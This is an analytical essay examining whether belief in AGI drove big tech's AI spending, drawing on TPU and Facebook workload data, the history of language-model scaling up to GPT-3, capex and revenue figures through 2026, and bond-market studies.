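| 2017 | $470 million | $37 billion | $28 billion | $5.1–15 billion | 3–9% |
| 2020 | $1.0–1.6 billion | $65 billion | $53 billion | $15–39 billion | 3–10% |
| 2024 | $13–22 billion | $123 billion | $134 billion | $84–155 billion | 8–22% |

Microsoft's figures are for fiscal years that end in June. The three companies' budgets include DeepMind but not the independent labs, so the last column adds the independent labs' costs to the total before dividing.

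DeepMind was still a small start-up in 2012 and 2013, so the share was probably smaller than in 2014.

The labs' costs for 2024 are the least certain. They include nearly $9 billion for OpenAI and between $3 billion and $6 billion for Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The low estimate for DeepMind is the $1.4 billion in its accounts. The high estimate is $7 billion, which would be right if Google gave it more than $5 billion of computing that the accounts leave out. Both totals omit newer labs such as Elon Musk's xAI.

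We can't tell from the last column whether the share rose between 2014 and 2020, because the ranges overlap almost completely. Comparing the labs' costs with the companies' whole R&D budgets shows a clearer trend, since we don't have to guess how much of each budget went to AI. The labs' costs equaled about 0.3% of those budgets in 2014, 1.3% in 2017, around 2% in 2020 and at least 10% in 2024. Most of the growth therefore came after 2020, and much of it probably came after ChatGPT showed that the labs could sell what they made.

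During the years when Google, Baidu and Facebook committed to deep learning, funding for AGI-oriented labs was too small to explain the three companies' budgets. That funding could still have influenced how the companies spent their budgets, for example if the labs' results led them to train larger models.

By 2024, companies' stated goals were almost no help in separating AGI spending from other AI spending. Meta, formerly Facebook, had made general intelligence a company goal, but it still used AI to rank posts and advertisements. If Meta spent the same share of its budget on AI as the other companies did, counting all of that spending as AGI spending would raise the AGI share to between roughly 40% and 50%.

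### What Google's computers ran

Google has published how its TPUs divided their work. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, collected the figures for four dates.

| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (training and inference) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and recommendation | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
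| Convolutional | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformer | None listed | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Recommendation networks predict what people will click on or watch. Recurrent networks handle sequences such as speech, and convolutional networks mostly handle images. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, are the basis of modern language models.

DeepMind appears directly in the figures for 2016. In their earlier paper, Jouppi and colleagues chose six networks to represent the TPU's work, and one of them was AlphaGo. Convolutional networks, including AlphaGo's, together took up 5% of the TPUs in use, so AlphaGo's own share was smaller than that only a few months after its most famous match. The other networks that the paper identifies were used for search, translation and images.

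This is good evidence that Google used its first TPUs mainly for products, but we can learn little from it about research. Those chips could only run networks that were already trained, and an AGI-oriented lab uses most of its computing for training. DeepMind could have used a large part of Google's training computers in 2016 without affecting the figures.

The October 2022 figures do cover training. They span 30 days on one generation of TPUs, the chips Google then used for over 90% of its training. They date from the month before ChatGPT's release, so they can't be a reaction to it. Transformers made up 57% of the training work. Large language models were 31% of the total, and smaller models related to Google's BERT were 26%.

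The share of this training that was for AGI would be 31% if every large language model counted, and 57% if every transformer did. Neither figure is right if Google trained many of these models for search, translation or its cloud customers. DeepMind also trained networks of other types, so 57% isn't a firm upper limit. The breakdown by workload does show that nearly a third of this training went to the type of model OpenAI was betting on, far more than you would expect from the labs' share of spending.

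The first and last columns don't show that recommendation lost ground to language, because one covers inference and the other training. The 2016 and 2020 columns are more comparable, since both cover inference, although on different chips. Between those years, transformers rose from nothing to 28%, all of which Jouppi and colleagues classify as BERT. Google was therefore already running transformers for its users on a large scale in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3.

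Recommendation models still accounted for about a quarter of the training in 2022. Google used these models for advertising, search ranking, YouTube and its app store. Its advertising models learned from more than a trillion examples and had to handle well over 100,000 requests per second.

### What Facebook's computers ran

Facebook's figures show an even more commercial use of neural networks. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*, measured the share of processor time that each type of neural network took when the company ran them for users. Recommendation models took about 79%, including 65% for three classes of them.

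The other types of network used very little processor time. A recommendation model turns facts, such as which pages somebody likes, into numbers by looking them up in enormous tables. These lookups alone took nearly 15% of the processors' time for AI inference, four times as much as convolutional networks, LeCun's speciality, and 20 times as much as recurrent ones. This implies that convolutional networks took under 4% and recurrent networks under 1%.

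This result depends on how we measure computing. The table lookups in recommendation systems read a lot from memory but do hardly any arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues found that a lookup does about 0.25 operations for each byte it reads, while a convolutional layer does 141. If we counted arithmetic instead of processor time, recommendation would look much smaller and image recognition much larger, although Facebook would have spent the same amount. Researchers who estimate the size of AI projects usually count arithmetic, so they tend to understate the size of the commercial systems.

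Facebook's figures cover only inference, so they show how the company used most of the AI computing that served its users, but they leave out nearly everything that FAIR did. They don't establish that FAIR was cheap, or that its researchers weren't trying to build human-level AI. Gupta and colleagues also note that recommendation had received relatively little attention from researchers despite the computing it consumed, so published research is a poor guide to where the money went.

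### The largest training runs

A lab can have a small share of all AI spending but a large share of the biggest experiments. Suppose training a record-breaking language model in 2020 cost $10 million. That would be less than 0.1% of what the three large companies spent on AI that year, even at the low estimate of $15 billion. A lab with a budget of $100 million could pay for it if its leaders were willing to spend a tenth of the budget on one model. Google had far more computing power, but a product team there would have had to justify using so much of it for a single experiment.

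Several of the best-known large training runs came from AGI-oriented labs, including DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Greg Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that building AGI was "actually a really expensive endeavor" because of the computing it required. Large companies without that aim also trained very large models, so the AGI-oriented labs' share of the biggest runs was well below 100%, but it was probably many times their share of AI spending.

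A small share of jobs can use much of a company's computing. Jouppi and colleagues sampled job sizes on Google's newest TPUs on one day in November 2022. About 29% used fewer than 64 chips, and only 8% used 2,048 or more. If these percentages count jobs, and large jobs ran for as long as small ones, that 8% used more than half of the chip time, because one job on 3,072 chips uses as much computing as 96 jobs on 32 chips.

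The largest training jobs also influenced what Google built. Jouppi and colleagues write that the scale of recent language models had led the company to expand its AI supercomputers from 256 chips to 4,096. To keep machines that large running, Google developed optical switches that could route around broken computers. The switches made up less than 5% of the machine's cost, so spending figures would not show their importance. If no one would have trained such large models without AGI-oriented labs, those labs influenced the direction of the field much more than their budgets suggest.

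## Would language models have been scaled up without labs aiming at AGI?

Adding up budgets could hide the main effect of belief in AGI. AGI-oriented labs had small budgets, but they may have set the direction of research if they were the only organisations willing to train a language model far larger than any product required. Anyone who thinks product revenue explains all the investment has to show that a company would have trained such a model anyway, to improve search, translation or office software.

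A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually describe its size by its number of parameters, most of which are adjustable weights. By February 2020, companies working on products had reached 17 billion parameters. That May, OpenAI reached 175 billion with GPT-3. People disagree about how long other companies would have taken to make that tenfold jump.

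### From translation to search

Google researchers developed the transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Earlier translation networks had to finish processing one word before starting the next. A transformer compares all the words in a sentence at once and calculates how much each should influence the others. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", a transformer can learn to connect "it" with "jug". Graphics chips and TPUs can do these comparisons in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger networks.

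In October 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer trained to predict words removed from ordinary text. Engineers then fine-tuned it by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as deciding whether a page answers a question. A year later Google announced that it was using BERT in Search, where it helped with queries whose meaning depends on a small word such as "to".

Companies had reasons to build larger language models that didn't depend on believing in AGI. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success prompted a "gold rush" towards ever larger models. Nvidia trained Megatron to show how to split a network across many of its chips. Microsoft, which had needed six months to copy BERT, released Turing-NLG 16 months after BERT came out. Turing-NLG was 50 times the size of BERT, and Microsoft hoped to use it for writing assistance and summaries in Office.

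### OpenAI's route to GPT-3

OpenAI trained its GPT models to predict the next token in ordinary text. It fine-tuned GPT-1 for each task, much as Google did with BERT, but with GPT-2 it tried skipping that step. The results would not have persuaded many product managers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) notes that this approach had scored only 4% on one set of questions.

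"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" introduced GPT-3, which could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. A user could type several English words with their French translations, then another English word, and GPT-3 would translate it without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. These scores matched or beat those of fine-tuned systems that also couldn't look anything up.

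Brown and colleagues gave practical reasons for wanting such a model. Fine-tuning can require thousands of labelled examples for each new task, and these are hard to collect for tasks such as critiquing a short story. A product company could have given the same reasons, so the purposes stated in the table don't show which models depended on belief in AGI.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Stated purpose |
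|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | Learn from raw text, then adapt to language tasks |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | Provide a base for fine-tuning on language tasks |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Perform tasks without fine-tuning |
| Megatron | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion | Train large models across many chips |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Compare training methods by treating every task as text in, text out |
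| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Hold a conversation on any subject |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Answer questions, summarise documents and help people write |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | Test whether a larger model learns tasks from a few examples |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | Up to 200 billion | Understand and generate Chinese |
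| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Study what improves with scale |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Replicate GPT-3 and share it with researchers |

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would work. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes and fitted formulas to the results. A scaling law is a formula of this kind. It predicts how a network's loss falls as engineers increase the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing used for training. The loss is lower when the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a network with N parameters and enough text and training, the formula is:

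L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest networks in the study, and 1.60 for 175 billion. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the right token, so the larger network would typically give that token a probability of about 20% (e^−1.60) instead of 10% (e^−2.30). The formula doesn't show what a network with that loss will be able to do. Brown and colleagues thought it only "plausible" that learning from examples would improve as well, and OpenAI had to trust that the trend would hold for a network more than a hundred times larger than any in the study.

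Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, guided the scaling study and pushed for the computing power to act on it. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by henryaj, quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the argument inside OpenAI. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new language model. Many of OpenAI's researchers doubted this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but other leaders backed him. According to henryaj's summary of Hao's account, Amodei saw scaling language models as the fastest path to AGI.

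This is close to the evidence needed to show that the investment depended on belief in AGI. OpenAI's leaders approved an expensive project despite their colleagues' doubts, and its champion wanted it because of AGI. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, cost $49 million, with a range of $15 million to $130 million. OpenAI's charity spent about as much in total in 2018. However, Hao reconstructed the argument years later, and OpenAI also needed results that would attract investors.

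### Scaling laws at Baidu

Researchers at Baidu looked for scaling laws for commercial reasons, and found them two years before OpenAI published its own. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) reports experiments on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition that used about 50 years of GPU time. In each field, errors fell along a predictable curve as the training data grew. The researchers wanted to know which work would "drive the most valuable product improvements", and they presented more data and computing as a less risky investment than the search for better network designs.

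They also cited earlier evidence from Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser that Amodei had worked on before he joined OpenAI. So Amodei, who pushed for scale at OpenAI, had already seen it work at a company that wanted better voice search. According to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book *Empire of AI*, OpenAI's work on scaling laws began as an AI safety project. Baidu's motive was different, but the research was similar. In September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) had also set out to predict errors from network and data size.

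Scaling laws would therefore have existed without AGI-oriented labs. But Baidu had its version in 2017 and did not build a model like GPT-3. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu recommended using the curves to set accuracy targets, find faults in models and decide how much data to collect. They also worked mostly with older types of network, so they had less reason than OpenAI to expect much from a single very large transformer.

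Product companies had a good reason to prefer smaller models, which need less computing each time they are used. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a transformer needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. By that estimate, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 500 times as much arithmetic per token as BERT, with 340 million. Google could justify running BERT on search queries, but it would have struggled to justify nearly 500 times the computing for each one.

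Yet Google was already using a comparable amount of computing for training. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* gives 1.1 × 10²³ operations for Google's chatbot Meena, over a third of the roughly 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The chatbot team used this computing to train a small network on the same text more than a hundred times. It could instead have trained a network of about 60 billion parameters, more than three times as large as Turing-NLG, on as much text as GPT-3 learned from.

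### The gap after GPT-3

A month after GPT-3, Google published GShard, which had 600 billion parameters but used only some of them for each token. The first published model to use more parameters than GPT-3 for every token was probably PanGu-α, which came out in 2021, 11 months after GPT-3, and was trained on 2,048 Huawei chips. Despite its size, PanGu-α had less training than GPT-3. In research for Rethink Priorities, Cottier counts a model as "GPT-3-like" only if its training took at least 10²³ operations, and lists nine such models besides GPT-3. PanGu-α is not among them.

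The nine models came out between May 2021 and spring 2022. Seven were from product companies, including HyperCLOVA from Naver in South Korea, Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs in Israel and ERNIE 3.0 Titan from Baidu. So companies whose stated purpose was not AGI were willing to pay for such models within two years of GPT-3. But the first to finish training, in December 2020, was Gopher from DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI.

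Publication dates are a poor measure of which lab was ahead. DeepMind waited a year to publish Gopher, and Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing the paper. That would put Gopher 14 months behind GPT-3. October may be too early, since Microsoft took up to six months after the July 2019 deal to build OpenAI's supercomputer. If OpenAI finished in January 2020 instead, Gopher was 11 months behind.

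If companies were imitating GPT-3, they would have taken longer on their own than these gaps suggest. Meta explicitly built OPT-175B as a copy, and PanGu-α's developers cited GPT-3 as evidence of what such large models could do. An engineer asking for $10 million of computing in 2021 could point to a model that already worked, which Amodei could not do in 2019. GPT-3 influenced even DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

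On the other hand, the gaps make belief look more important than it was if companies wanted a model like GPT-3 but lacked the chips or software. Rethink Priorities names access to computing as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI, and OpenAI didn't release its training software, so other developers had to write their own. Waiting also saved money. The final training run cost an estimated $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, partly because newer Nvidia chips were up to six times as efficient. Even a company convinced that scaling would work might have waited for that price. And if OpenAI hadn't existed, Microsoft could have given more chips to its own Turing team.

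The world wasn't short of chips. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from July 2020, estimates that training GPT-3 over a year would take $5 million worth of V100s, about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. The difficulty was connecting thousands of chips into one system and finding people who could keep it running. Google had both the chips and the people. Rethink Priorities concludes that Google and DeepMind mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable.

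### Did the richer labs lack conviction?

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2020 that OpenAI's competitors had the hardware, money and staff to build GPT-3 but lacked conviction in the hypothesis that simple networks become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. He thought Google Brain was too practical to gamble on this. It had built GShard, but mostly because it expected to use something like it in Google Translate. DeepMind wanted AGI but expected to get there by inventing the right algorithms one at a time, with the brain as a guide. OpenAI had less money than DeepMind and couldn't beat it at that approach, so it bet on scale.

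If Branwen is right, belief in AGI was not enough. DeepMind's founders and Yann LeCun believed in it, but neither of their labs was the first to train a model like GPT-3. OpenAI's leaders believed both in AGI and that scale was the way to reach it. A company could have shared their belief in scale without caring about AGI, as Baidu's researchers partly did, but it would have needed a product to justify the cost.

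Branwen's main evidence was that nobody had followed OpenAI. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, he noted that no published model except GPT-3 and models like GShard had exceeded Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind started training Gopher the next month and did not announce it for a year, so the absence of published models was weak evidence of what the labs believed.

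He also doubted that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. But in May 2022 he wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that several had built their own GPT-3s and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling. This is compatible with his claim that they had lacked conviction in 2020, but it also means they were easier to persuade than he had expected. A striking result from another team might have persuaded them too.

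### Google's unreleased chatbots

Some people at Google believed strongly in chatbots. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023) reports that Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who had dreamed since childhood of computers that could hold a convincing conversation, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined him, and the team gave Meena more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. As early as 2020, they were looking for ways to put it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users.

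Google let them keep building the chatbot but refused to release it. Executives said it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, which covered problems such as bias and offensive answers. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler. Executives also worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to start their own company. ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* takes its title from a later remark by Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business.

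These chatbots are the best reply to Branwen, because they show that a product company could fund large language models for a product. But Meena was small, and Google first demonstrated LaMDA a year after GPT-3, so neither shows that Google would have reached GPT-3's scale without OpenAI's example. Google's earlier chatbot work also wasn't free of AGI belief. Larry Page hired Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea that machines would surpass human intelligence, in 2013, and Kurzweil built several chatbots at Google.

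### How long a delay?

Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months before specialists would otherwise have expected a model like it, with a 90% range of 5 to 17 months. This is a weighted average of three estimates. The average trend in training compute implied a date of June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3's actual date (30% weight). Leading models often used about ten times more compute than the trend, and allowing for that reduced the gap to 2 months (50%). A researcher who had trained large language models told him that GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in this direction about 12 months early (20%). Cottier also guessed, with great uncertainty, that knowing about GPT-3 sped up scaling at Google and DeepMind by 6 months, with a range of 1 to 18.

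Extrapolating from the growth of the product companies' own models gives a similar answer. The models grew 50-fold in the 16 months from BERT to Turing-NLG, doubling in size about every 2.8 months. At that rate, the companies would have reached 175 billion parameters nine or ten months later, around December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. But they probably couldn't have kept up that rate as costs rose, and the lack of new models that Branwen noticed in October 2020 suggests they hadn't. At half the rate, they would have reached that size in autumn 2021, 16 months after GPT-3, and at a third of the rate, in mid-2022, about two years after it.

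Both methods include too much of OpenAI's influence. Cottier's trend includes models from AGI-oriented labs, Nvidia based Megatron closely on GPT-2, and BERT's designers made one version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. Without OpenAI, the product companies' models might have grown more slowly from 2018 on.

Without OpenAI, a model of GPT-3's size might have been trained six months to two years later, most likely about one year. Without any AGI-oriented labs, including DeepMind, the delay might have been one to three years. The lower estimates are based on Google's spending on Meena and how fast companies were already enlarging their models. The upper estimates are based on the falling price of computing. By 2022, the final training run for a model of that size cost under $2 million, and only one of the many companies that could afford it would have needed to try. The public might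 have waited longer for a chatbot, since Google had one by 2020 and chose not to release it.

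## Has belief in AGI driven the spending since ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined capex of about $155 billion. From July to September 2026 alone, they spent more than $210 billion. Mark Zuckerberg now says he wants Meta to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks, so belief in AGI is a more obvious explanation for the spending than it was in 2013. But the companies also have far more customers for AI than they did then.

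### Capex since 2022

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, most of the 2022 and 2023 figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026), and most of the 2026 figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Microsoft's figures before 2025 are calculated from Platformonomics' growth rates. Many of the figures include servers obtained through finance leases, a way of buying on credit, so they are higher than totals that count only cash spending.

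| Period | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 64 | 31 | 29 | 155 |
| 2023 | 32 | 53 | 28 | 41 | 154 |
| 2024 | 53 | 84 | 39 | 76 | 251 |
| 2025 | 92 | 135 | 72 | 118 | 416 |
| July–September 2026 | 51 | 79 | 35 | 45 | 210 |
| All of 2026 (plans in October) | 195–205 | 220 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

Most of the figures up to 2025 are based on the companies' annual accounts, which auditors check. The quarterly figures are unaudited, and the last row is a forecast.

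Total capex didn't rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. Meta and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut their capex, and Platformonomics notes that Google took more than a year to speed up its building noticeably. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capex by 45%. This order fits poorly with the claim that belief in AGI drove the spending, because Google's founders had called AI their ultimate aim since 2000 and Meta's research lab had worked on human-level AI for a decade. Data centres take a long time to plan, so the delay may partly reflect construction. But the main change by 2024 was that ChatGPT had shown there was a market.

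The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that capex at the four companies and Oracle grew by 72% a year from spring 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 15 months. Part of the later increase went on higher prices. After the first-quarter results of 2026, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) observed that executives complained most about the soaring cost of components.

The companies' operations now barely cover this spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the four spent $496.7 billion in cash on property and equipment, while their operations brought in $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares. Together with Oracle, the four also sold $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, according to LaC News24's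 *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). They therefore depend more on outside investors than Google and Facebook did in 2013.

### What customers pay

AI revenue is almost as hard to isolate as AI spending, because most of it is inside the companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computers for every purpose. The source for Google Cloud's revenue below is Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026); for AWS, it is Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times; and for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, it is LaC News24. The other two figures are from Ehsan's *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (2026).

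| Measure | Amount | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue, July–September 2026 | $30.7 billion, up 103% in a year | Quarterly accounts, unaudited |
| AWS revenue, same quarter | $46 billion, up 39% | Quarterly accounts, unaudited |
| Azure revenue, same quarter | Up 48% | Growth rate from management, unaudited |
| Microsoft's AI revenue, early 2026 | Over $37 billion a year | Management's estimate, unaudited |
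| Google Cloud's backlog, early 2026 | Over $460 billion | Contracts for future services, unaudited at that date |

Microsoft's $37 billion is a run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. It is the only figure in the table meant to measure AI alone, and Microsoft decides what counts as AI. The enormous backlog is worth only what customers can eventually pay. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

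Google Cloud's operating profit is better evidence of demand. It tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion a quarter. But it somewhat overstates the return on the investment, because Google spreads the cost of a server over its useful life, so most of the cost of the servers it bought in 2026 will reduce profits in later years. Google also counts sales of its TPU chips as cloud revenue, and the buyers may not order more every quarter.

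### How much revenue would justify the spending?

A break-even test asks how much extra revenue the new equipment must bring in each year to cover its cost:

required revenue = (yearly depreciation + investors' return) / margin

Depreciation is the cost of the equipment divided by the years it lasts. The margin here is the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and everything else except the equipment.

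The midpoint of the four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 is $730 billion. Assuming they would otherwise have kept spending $155 billion a year, as in 2022, the increase is $575 billion. Alphabet said that about 65% of its recent technical investment went on servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres. Applying that split to all four companies, and assuming the buildings last 20 years, gives depreciation of about $72 billion a year. If investors want a 10% annual return on the money still tied up, which is on average about half the original sum, that adds $29 billion. With a margin of 50% before these two costs, the companies need about $202 billion of extra revenue each year.

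The result depends on the margin and on how long the servers last. If competition made the servers obsolete after three years, the companies would need about $327 billion a year. If the servers lasted six years but the margin was only 35%, they would need about $289 billion.

So far, cloud revenue has grown roughly as much as the spending requires. By the same method, the 2025 increase in spending requires about $92 billion a year in added revenue, and at the latest quarter's rate, Google Cloud and AWS together take in about $114 billion a year more than they did a year ago. But Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. That would require another $297 billion a year, bringing the total for 2026 and 2027 to about $500 billion a year, nearly as much as Alphabet's entire current revenue.

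Google Cloud and AWS could supply that if both grew by 40% a year for three years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that he believed AWS could grow that fast in 2027 and 2028, and that it could be a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years. His forecast is ambitious, and he had an obvious interest in making it. But a company could accept it without believing in AGI, because it requires only that a great many businesses pay for useful AI.

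Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. They assume that companies invest until the last dollar breaks even, and calculate how productive AI must become to justify the investment they expect in 2027. A company's ideal stock of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so they can infer from a surge in investment how much improvement companies expect. They find that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7. With no further breakthrough, this would add a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, which is a great deal for one technology but far less than people usually expect of AGI. Further breakthroughs would raise the total to as much as 58 points, but the investment can be justified without them.

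The model assumes that managers invest to maximise value. If they are instead spending out of fear or enthusiasm, the figure of 2.7 describes what would have to happen to justify the spending, not what they believe.

### What executives tell investors

On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. He reasoned that Google could find other uses for spare data centres, whereas falling behind would do more lasting damage. This argument is about competition, and it holds whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. In October 2026 he defended the spending by pointing to results. According to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, he said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years because of AI features, and that Google was adding capacity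 to meet demand from cloud customers.

Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" but talked about cloud customers. Fitzgerald, who has written about capital spending for a decade, counted how often executives said "superintelligence" when presenting that quarter's results, and found no uses at Amazon or Google. The count covers only one word in one quarter, so it would have missed an executive who said "AGI" instead.

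Satya Nadella has been openly sceptical. In a podcast interview in February 2025, he dismissed AI companies' claims to have reached AGI as a kind of benchmark hacking, and suggested judging AI by whether it made the economy grow much faster. Microsoft's spending fits his caution. In late 2024, while renegotiating its partnership with OpenAI, the company slowed data centre construction and gave up leases on sites that would have used gigawatts of power, Platformonomics reports. It has since sped up again, but in October 2026 it was the only one of the four to lower its spending plans, because other companies delivered capacity late.

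Zuckerberg is the exception. In June 2025 he reorganised Meta's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and put it under Alexandr Wang, after Meta bought about half of Wang's company, Scale AI, for more than $14 billion. The next month, he published a letter saying that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version. That September, he said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly and missing superintelligence was the greater risk. His argument resembles Pichai's, except that the loss he describes from building too slowly depends on AGI arriving soon.

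Meta also has the weakest ordinary explanation for its capex, which was 44% of its revenue in 2025. The other three can rent their computers to cloud customers, while Meta must recover most of its costs through its own products. It used AI to improve advertising long before ChatGPT, but Platformonomics doubts that better advertising could justify hundreds of billions of dollars. In October 2026 Meta told investors that its new AI system, Muse, was very expensive to run. The company expected Muse to become profitable once the system was more than ten times as efficient and had revenue "at scale".

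Even at Meta, the timing suggests that other causes played a part. Meta's capex rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, but in January 2025, five months before setting up the new lab, Zuckerberg had already announced plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year. Most of the increase was therefore planned before the superintelligence campaign, though belief in AGI could still have been a cause, since he had made general intelligence a company goal in 2024. On the generous assumption that Meta would still be spending what it did in 2022 without Zuckerberg's belief in AGI, that belief would account for about $109 billion, or 19%, of the four companies' $575 billion increase in 2026.

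Executives give reasons that investors will like, as Sam Altman did when he promised to make Microsoft money. Pichai or Jassy could likewise expect AGI and talk about cloud contracts because the contracts reassure shareholders more. But if they don't expect shareholders to approve the spending for AGI alone, they need a commercial case whether or not they believe AGI is coming.

### Do bond markets expect AGI?

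Economists have tried to find out whether investors expect AGI by looking at bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the fact that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect extinction have little reason to save either. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer higher interest. A standard version of the formula is:

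r = ρ + p + γg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define a good outcome from transformative AI as growth above 30% a year, and at 30% the rate would be 31%. Even a 10% chance of such growth in a given year would raise that year's rate by about 2.5 percentage points.

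The researchers tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. They found that higher growth expectations raised long-term real rates. Yet 30- to 50-year rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, so either investors thought AGI was far off or the market was badly wrong. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

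*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on American government bonds changed around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

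To check whether chance could explain the falls, the economists drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls as large as the real ones were rare, with a p-value of 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on either side, the p-value was 0.132, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and much less around the other 13.

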